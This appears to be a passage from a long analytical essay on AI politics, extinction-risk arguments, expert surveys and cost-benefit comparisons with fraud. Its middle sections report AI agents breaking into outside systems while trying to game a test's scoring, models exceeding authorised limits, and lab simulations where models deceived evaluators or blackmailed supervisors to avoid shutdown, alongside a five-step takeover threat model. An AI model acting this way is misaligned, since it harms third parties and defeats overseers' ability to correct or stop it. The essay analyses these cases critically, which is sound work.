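| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Well-known backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

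Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost his congressional primary in June. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against him that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, cancelled a second donation of the same size.

Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network but barred it from using the money on elections. Such a gift can still free other money for campaigns, which weakens the condition.

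More AI money went to politicians who are generally less keen on regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. They may have had other reasons for supporting the party. But an industry united behind a plan to use regulation to gain a monopoly would not have spent so much on politicians who are less keen on regulation.

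Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because a company would pay for stricter rules whether it sincerely feared catastrophe or wanted to burden its competitors. The details of the rules it asks for are better evidence of its motives.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay themselves. It would also sharply restrict the government's power to stop a model:

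- The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.
- That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so independently.
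- Federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Mowshowitz, who had rejected the charge of capture, concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's policy staff had put business interests and concern about political risk ahead of safety.

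Charlie Bullock, an AI law researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the draft "pretty reasonable", but noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still hesitate to give emergency powers to a president who dislikes a particular AI company. Anthropic had some reason to worry, because American export-control restrictions had forced it to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks in June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, told critics that the draft left state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability in place. He promised to revise the section on state law, as *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports.

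Anthropic's draft is the best evidence so far that a company can use its reputation for safety to shape the law in its own favour. But it doesn't fit Vance's theory very well, because he suspects the companies of wanting strict rules that smaller rivals can't cope with. The draft exempted smaller rivals and would have protected Anthropic from strong enforcement. If this is regulatory capture, the remedy is a stricter law, which Vance and Sacks don't want.

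### What would chip limits cost the companies?

The capture argument is weakest against strict GPU limits, because the AI companies aren't asking for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban even training runs the size of GPT-4's, and Amodei rejects such a halt. Under the treaty, Anthropic and OpenAI could still sell their existing models, but they could not train the larger successors that investors are paying for.

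He does support export controls, which do his company little harm. They reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Anthropic can still buy as many chips as it can afford. Supporting them is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than supporting limits on his own data centres would be.

A moderate limit on everyone could suit the leading companies. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because the others do, so if all of them had to slow down together, they could save money and keep their positions. Cigarette companies may have benefited in a similar way when the United States banned their television and radio advertising in 1971, because they no longer had to match each other's spending on it. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would also remove some cheap competition. But the plan's ceiling on capabilities would rule out much of the growth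 that justifies the companies' share prices, and Kokotajlo, who leads the project behind the plan, left the industry.

### How people who feared AI helped to build it

Unlike the other two arguments, the acceleration argument rests on well-documented events. Ben Landau-Taylor, who doubts that superintelligence is near, tells the history in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, tells much the same story in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024):

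- **DeepMind.** Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to found. Hassabis then asked another of its founders, the investor Peter Thiel, for money, and Thiel provided $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, invested the following year.
- **OpenAI.** Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015, and months later they helped to found the company. Altman has written, partly to tease him, that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board.
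- **Anthropic.** Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI to start it in 2021, citing concerns about alignment. Tallinn led its first large funding round, worth $124 million. A further $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the largest effective altruist donors.

Effective altruists also supplied the AI companies with staff. From 2015 they invited the heads of AI laboratories to recruit at their conferences. Torres explains that many effective altruists thought somebody would build superhuman AI sooner or later, so they wanted it to be people who cared about safety. Landau-Taylor says he had already asked two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether their warnings might inspire people to build AI faster, and both agreed that this was plausible.

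The two histories make it very likely that people who feared AI caused these companies to be founded earlier than they otherwise would have been, though how much earlier is unclear. It is hard to believe Torres's claim that there would probably be no race at all without these people. Hinton and two of his students set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 with an image-recognition program trained on two gaming GPUs, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Large technology companies had plenty of reasons to develop both.

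Even a small acceleration would matter to the victims of scams. If the movement brought capable chatbots forward by a year or two, fraudsters got them that much sooner. Critics who care about present harms rarely make this point, although it is better supported than the claim that warnings of extinction use up public attention.

The same history counts against the marketing argument, at least as an explanation of the founders' motives, because their fears came before their products. The history also doesn't show that limiting GPUs would now be a mistake, since people who helped start a race can still have good reasons to want it slowed.

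Landau-Taylor replies that they are repeating the error with governments. He predicts that if they convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will spend heavily on military AI instead of restraining the technology. Some of this has happened. In September 2026, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". But the officials behind the slogan say they reject the warnings, and they would have wanted to stay ahead of China anyway.

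## Is the larger risk still speculative?

The risk of an AI catastrophe is still speculative, but less so than in 2023. Nobody has seen an AI system come close to wiping out humanity, and nobody can calculate the chance that one will. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without permission. This makes some of the steps towards a catastrophe more plausible, though nothing so far shows how AI would kill everyone.

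### Three meanings of "speculative"

A critic who calls a danger speculative may mean that it has never happened, that nobody can estimate how likely it is, or that nobody has explained how it would happen. These are separate complaints, and familiar dangers differ in which of them apply:

| Danger | Has it happened? | Do records give a probability? | Is it clear how it would happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
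| AI-enabled scams | Yes, every day | Roughly | Yes |
| A large asteroid strike | Yes, long ago | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war between great powers | No | No | Yes |
| AI catastrophe, as things stood in spring 2023 | No | No | Only in outline |
| AI catastrophe, as things stand in December 2026 | No, but some early steps have | No | There is evidence for some steps, but not for extinction |

Few people dismiss nuclear war as speculative, although two great powers have never fought one. They take it seriously because the missiles exist and tests have shown what the warheads do, so they know how it would happen. The risk of extinction from AI is also more fairly judged by whether the steps that would lead to it have started to occur, since it would be unreasonable to wait for an extinction before worrying about one.

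The usual account of an AI catastrophe has about five steps:

1. Developers build AI that is better than people at the things that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and research.
2. The AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend.
3. It evades or resists attempts to correct it.
4. It gains control of money, computers or infrastructure.
5. It kills everyone, or permanently takes away people's ability to decide their own future.

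The argument that an AI would resist correction and seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals tend to require the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is a high score on a test cannot get one after somebody turns it off. In spring 2023 the argument was almost entirely theoretical, because models then could not act alone for long enough to test it.

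### What the accidents of 2026 add

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability, and the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what their agents were doing, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg analysis. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, as the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

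These accidents are evidence for the second and third steps, unintended goals and evading control. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They treated another company's computers as a means of getting a good score, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Large numbers of agents also cooperated without anyone having planned it.

But this was a hacking test, so the agents were supposed to break into something, and the test was poorly contained. The agents were trying to beat a scoring system, and people stopped them. Breaking into a website also gives no evidence about how an AI could kill eight billion people.

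Some laboratory experiments come closer to showing resistance to control. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. Researchers design such scenarios to find out whether a model will ever misbehave, so the results show that models can do so but not how often they would in ordinary use.

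In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's own rules, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. This is evidence for the first step, since hacking is one way to gain power, but it isn't evidence about whether the model would hack against its developer's wishes. A company might exaggerate when it grades its own products, but this grade was inconvenient for OpenAI because it led the company to restrict the model's full hacking abilities to a small group.

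AI companies also slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta delayed a model, and Anthropic put off training its next one. The delays suggest that the companies take the problems seriously enough to lose money over them. But a company that thought extinction was impossible would still hold back a model that might hack its customers.

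How much the accidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such accidents if AI is heading for catastrophe ÷ chance of them if it is not)

Suppose someone put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thought such accidents three times as likely if AI was heading for catastrophe as if it was not. The accidents would raise their odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. Someone who expected AI agents to misbehave in either case would barely change their estimate. A sceptic can therefore accept everything METR found and still doubt the risk, unless they doubted it because they thought AI would never do such things.

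Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is much more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

It is also unsettled whether AI can keep improving itself until it far surpasses people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. The essay points out that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

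### Why nobody can calculate the odds

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the result is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent, and at 20 per cent each it is about 0.03 per cent. Reasonable people could hold any of these views about steps that nobody has observed, yet the highest result is about 1,000 times the lowest. The estimate can also mislead because it leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step.

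Some of the people who put numbers on the risk admit that their estimates are speculative. When Hinton endorsed a 10 per cent risk within a decade, he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bloomberg's analysts say that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that their second-best answer is "probably not", though they find the odds worryingly high.

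Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that it is not a measurement. People can also easily distort such figures when they repeat them. Shendruk herself quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

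### What researchers answer when asked about extinction

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a group with links to people who worry about existential risk. For its 2023 survey, according to its *FAQ*, the group invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation did not mention risk, and the group paid participants. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, responded.

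The survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some participants saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one that gave people's inability to control AI as the cause. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the version without a time limit or a specified cause. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

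AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18 per cent, with 1,489 answers to this question. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust.

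People who cite these surveys often omit that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". Nobody knows how much of that 10 per cent was for extinction. AI Impacts concedes that the share may be low, because some participants wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

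There are several other reasons for caution:

- **Who responds.** A researcher who ignored the invitation told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people who want to be heard may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that participants who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.
- **How much thought they give it.** The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most participants carry out "a careful risk analysis".
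- **How the survey asks for a number.** In a separate 2023 study, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts answers that researchers have found this effect only once, and that people who meant a tiny number could have written 0 or 1 per cent.

Wording affects the answers even to less emotional questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that different framings of a question produce substantially different results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical milestones. They expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116.

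AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It makes the more modest claim that the surveys show some people who work in AI are worried. The results support that claim, since the typical participant gave a probability far above zero.

### What researchers say without a prompt

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, seems to contradict these results. The team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Much larger shares named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent).

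O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and their co-authors call this a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks. The figure depends partly on how they sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk, but people who worry about existential risk would include much of both. The three categories total at most 8.4 per cent, still a small minority.

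Both surveys can be right, because their questions differed. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, whereas the London team asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher can put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still answer "misinformation" to the second question, because misinformation is already here. An open question therefore misses serious concerns that are not at the top of someone's mind. Asking for a probability has a different flaw, which is that people who had never considered the subject may still give a number.

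Only 0.9 per cent of the researchers named fraud in the open text box, about a quarter as many as named existential risk. If so few mentions meant that extinction was a minor concern, scams would be an even smaller one. But when O'Donovan and colleagues gave the same researchers a list of possible harms, cybercrime was among the three they chose most often. Some researchers who wrote about malicious use may also have had scams in mind.

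Neither large survey reflects the events of 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the London survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More recent polls are small. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent found this very plausible and 33 per cent somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most respondents still saw the main dangers in how people use AI. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematicians put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents called it low, and others said too little is known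 to estimate it (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, both far short of extinction. By most estimates, fraud of all kinds already costs more than $100 billion a year.

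### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, about the beliefs behind their views on AI risk. Respondents fell into two groups: those who see AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off, and those who expect advanced AI to act as an agent and try to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate them.

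Only 21 per cent of participants knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the arguments. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. This suggests that unfamiliarity explains only part of the disagreement.

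The accidents of 2026 count against the simplest version of the tool view. OpenAI's agents were software that people could turn off, but first somebody had to notice what they were doing.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Marcus's point that humanity could survive a machine takeover separates two probabilities that many warnings combine:

chance of extinction = chance of a takeover × chance that a takeover kills everyone

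If there were a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and a takeover had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from a takeover would be 2 per cent.

Safety researchers have two answers. First, they argue that the remaining 8 per cent would be nearly as bad, because people who permanently lose control of their future have suffered an existential catastrophe even if they survive. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for its own purposes, much as builders destroy an anthill without hating ants.

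The second answer assumes a lot about what a superintelligence would want, and nobody has evidence about that. The first is stronger, but making it means giving up the widely reported claim that AI will probably "kill us all". Marcus has a good case against that claim and a weaker one against worrying about a takeover.

### Crises and the end of civilisation

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, thinks the argument that AI poses an extinction risk is too vague. When pressed for details, Coxon mentioned a new virus or a series of hacks on critical infrastructure. Bremmer classes these as "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation. He adds that people once panicked about printing presses, radio and television.

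The usual reply is that nobody can describe in advance how a more capable opponent will win. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict the result. Hinton made a similar point on *Newsnight*, where he listed viruses, cyberattacks and manipulation and said there were "countless other ways". The analogy is only partly convincing, because we know the champion will win from many past games between champions and beginners, whereas humanity has never faced a superintelligence.

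David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, describes a more concrete route to catastrophe without a sudden attack. In the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he says people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as it automates more of the economy. This partly answers Richards and colleagues, because AI would depend less on people as companies automate more jobs. But Krueger's route is slow, so people would have time to reverse it, and it explains how they might lose control better than how they would all die.

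Bremmer's comparison with earlier panics is weaker because an AI system, unlike a printing press, can break into another company's systems to get a better result. But he does not need the comparison, because he already expects AI systems to go rogue and cause damage. He mainly disagrees with safety researchers about whether people could recover afterwards.

### Whose expertise counts?

Philip Ball, in Prospect, objects to the assumption that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill us. He argues that the field has always seen the human mind very differently from the scientists who study it. For example, Hinton suspects that today's AI is conscious, and very few cognitive scientists agree. Ball also considers "artificial general intelligence" an arbitrary collection of skills that companies can measure and sell. Bender told him that society needs "many different kinds of expertise"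 to counter the power of technology companies.

Safety researchers can reply that their argument does not depend on consciousness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not they felt anything. AI developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. Many of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys share the worry, so it extends beyond industry.

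But training neural networks does not make someone an expert on pandemics, power grids or war. Field uses the same reasoning against the sceptics when he says that skill in machine learning is not expertise in AI safety. AI researchers are well placed to judge whether a model will evade its developers' control, but virologists and epidemiologists know more about whether an engineered disease could kill everyone, and none of the large surveys of AI researchers put that question to them. Ball notes that helping to build a biological weapon may be hard in practice.

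## How should certain losses be weighed against an uncertain catastrophe?

The useful comparison is between what one more dollar, or hour of an official's time, would do about each problem. A certain loss doesn't automatically deserve priority over an uncertain one. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, using money they could certainly have spent on something else. But even the size of a possible catastrophe isn't enough to put it first, because money spent on preventing it may achieve nothing.

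### The effective altruist test

Effective altruists often compare problems by three factors. The movement's careers-advice organisation defines them in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

- **Scale** is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Neglectedness** is how little money and staff the problem already gets. People usually take the best opportunities first, so extra money tends to achieve less in a crowded field.
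- **Tractability**, or solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources.

Multiplying the three gives the good done by each extra dollar, so a huge problem can be a poor place to spend money. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few people work on its causes, but 80,000 Hours notes that many scientists think it is very hard to prevent.

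Donors spend very roughly $100 million a year on AI safety research. Suppose that banks, platforms and the police spend $10 billion a year on fighting fraud. Another $1 million would increase safety research by 1 per cent and anti-fraud work by 0.01 per cent, so safety research would be 100 times as neglected. This advantage would be cancelled if fraud were 100 times as tractable, for example if doubling the anti-fraud budget removed a tenth of all fraud and doubling the safety budget removed a thousandth of the risk of extinction. Banks can estimate the effect on fraud from experience, but nobody has the experience to estimate the effect on extinction risk.

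The result also depends on how one defines the problems. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem usually looks better than a broad one. Fraud is a crowded field, for example, but scam adverts that users have reported and the platform has ignored are a narrow problem with an obvious remedy. The organisation also suggests asking whether markets or governments will deal with a problem anyway. British banks now have to refund many victims, which gives them a reason to spend more on prevention. Platforms that earn money from scam adverts have less reason to do so, and a campaigner might achieve more by focusing on them.

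A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against neglectedness*, criticises the test itself. For some problems, most of the benefit comes only with the last part of the solution, so it makes little sense to value each percentage point of progress separately. Chip controls may be like this. A treaty that covered 90 per cent of the world's AI chips might provide much less than 90 per cent of the protection, if the rest were enough for a secret project. Fraud prevention is different, because every fraudulent transfer a bank stops helps somebody, even if all the others go through.

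### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. One reduces fraud and the other reduces the risk of human extinction. All the numbers here are assumptions:

- Fraud costs $20 billion a year, close to what Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, and the programme cuts it by 1 per cent for one year.
- There are 8 billion people, and saving a life is worth $1 million.

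The fraud programme saves $20 billion × 0.01 = $200 million. The lives of everyone on Earth are worth 8 billion × $1 million = $8 quadrillion. Dividing the first result by the second gives the reduction in risk at which the two programmes are equally good:

$200 million ÷ $8 quadrillion = 0.000000025, or 2.5 in 100 million

If the other programme reduces the chance of extinction by more than this, it does more good. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

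| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk, per billion |
|---|---|
| As above | 25 |
| The fraud programme cuts losses by 10 per cent | 250 |
| Fraud really costs $196 billion, the FTC's estimate for 2024 | 245 |
| Each dollar stolen counts as ten, because victims can't afford the loss | 250 |
| All three of these changes together | 24,500 |
| Only the lives of 330 million Americans count | 606 |
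| A life is worth $11.8 million, a figure American regulators use | 2 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives count as well | 0.00002 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than a billion. Even the highest, about 2.5 in 100,000, sounds small, which is why safety researchers find such calculations persuasive. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, a programme need only remove one part in 400,000 of it to match the fraud programme in the original example. But if the risk is one in a billion, even eliminating it would not be enough. A critic can therefore reject the extinction programme either because the danger is almost nil or because the programme wouldn't work.

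Critics distrust this method mainly because it is harder to know whether regulating GPUs would work. A government can try a fraud programme in some regions and compare losses there with losses elsewhere. But no experiment could detect a cut in the risk of catastrophe of 2.5 in 100 million, or one in 40 million. An analyst could honestly guess a number 100 times larger, or zero, and that guess would decide the result. Regulation might even increase the risk, as other safety efforts may have done. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million partly to make AI safer, and critics think the grant helped speed up the AI race.

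The largest funder in the field did not start from precise numbers either. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" consisting of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Nick Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute. The decision therefore relied on trust in a small group of people. This does not show that Karnofsky was wrong, and the events of 2026 make his judgement look better than it did.

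A government that spends nothing because it refuses to guess is still acting as if spending would achieve nothing. A rough calculation can at least show which assumption people disagree about, but it can't support a precise ranking, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. The organization's scores sometimes suggest that working on one problem is 10,000 times as good as working on another, and it doesn't believe the difference is that large.

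### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give you a thousand times its value. You refuse because you are almost sure he is lying. He raises the offer to a trillion times, then keeps raising it. If you decide by multiplying probability by reward, and your doubts grow more slowly than his promises, you eventually have to hand over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager, which Richards and colleagues compared with the argument about extinction, this version needs no infinite reward.

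Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom wrote a well-known version two years later. People who worry about AI have long known about it, and they usually answer, as they do to Pascal's wager, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. The tiny number in the break-even calculation is the effect of one modest programme, and ordinary safety measures have tiny effects too. A seat belt saves a life on only a minute fraction of journeys, but it is still reasonable to wear one.

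This answer is sound but limited. Crash records show how many lives seat belts save in total, and dividing that total by the number of journeys gives the small figure for each journey. Nobody knows the equivalent total for AI safety. A claim that a major international effort would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4 is uncertain, but one can examine the reasons for it. A claim that a single workshop cuts the risk by one in a billion, and therefore does more good than catching a gang of fraudsters, is much closer to the mugger's claim.

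### Are there really so many future lives to save?

The last row of the table uses a figure from Bostrom, who supposed in 2013 that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the ethics behind this but disputes the arithmetic.

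He argues that Bostrom's reduction is much larger than it looks. Those 10¹⁶ lives are possible only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. For even a one-in-100-million chance of that, extinction risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's existential risk at 15 to 20 per cent. The reduction therefore means making the world nearly 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way for a billion years, which nobody alive today can do.

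Thorstad also objects that such estimates leave out other dangers. Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. He reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk from biological catastrophes by 1 per cent. By one of the original methods, the programme costs between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life saved. If total extinction risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If, in addition, the programme makes only the present century safer, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. By the most favourable of the original methods, the corrected cost is only $250 to $1,000, so the result depends heavily on the starting estimate.

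His remaining objection is that these calculations assume a constant population, whereas standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

Oddly, this means pessimists have less reason to work on any one existential risk for the sake of the distant future, because they expect humanity to have a short future anyway. They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is high now but will soon fall permanently. Some people who fear AI believe something like this, but they rely on another assumption that nobody can test, which is that a superintelligence that shared human values would protect people from most other dangers.

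*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from within the effective altruism movement, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future lives. That number is so large that even a small chance of it being right would outweigh all of Thorstad's corrections. But the argument would then depend on an enormous reward that nobody can check, as in Pascal's mugging.

Thorstad's criticism is strong against arguments that rely on the distant future, but it does not affect the break-even figure of 2.5 in 100 million, which is based only on the 8 billion people alive now.

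### Prevention for the sake of people alive today

One can argue seriously for spending much more on preventing catastrophes without relying on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley do so in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Regulators observe how much people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. In 2021, the Department of Transportation used values from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life saved.

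The two philosophers propose a ten-year package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest value of a life. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they reduce it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

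The package therefore passes the test as long as it cuts the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. As in the simpler calculation, the weak point is that the 0.1 points are a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This seems reasonable for the package as a whole, as most of the money would go on vaccines, protective equipment and the detection of new diseases. The package contains no limits on GPUs, and only about $10 billion would go on AI, for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley calculate that this research pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 1.5 in 100,000.

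They also explain why governments should not use the longtermist argument. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a state should cut pensions, medical care and public parks for tiny reductions in the risk of catastrophe. Voters would never accept this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it relies on what citizens would pay to protect themselves.

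The economist Charles Jones asks the question about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. His model yields a simple rule, in which the share of income to spend on prevention, divided by the share to spend on everything else, equals

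effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

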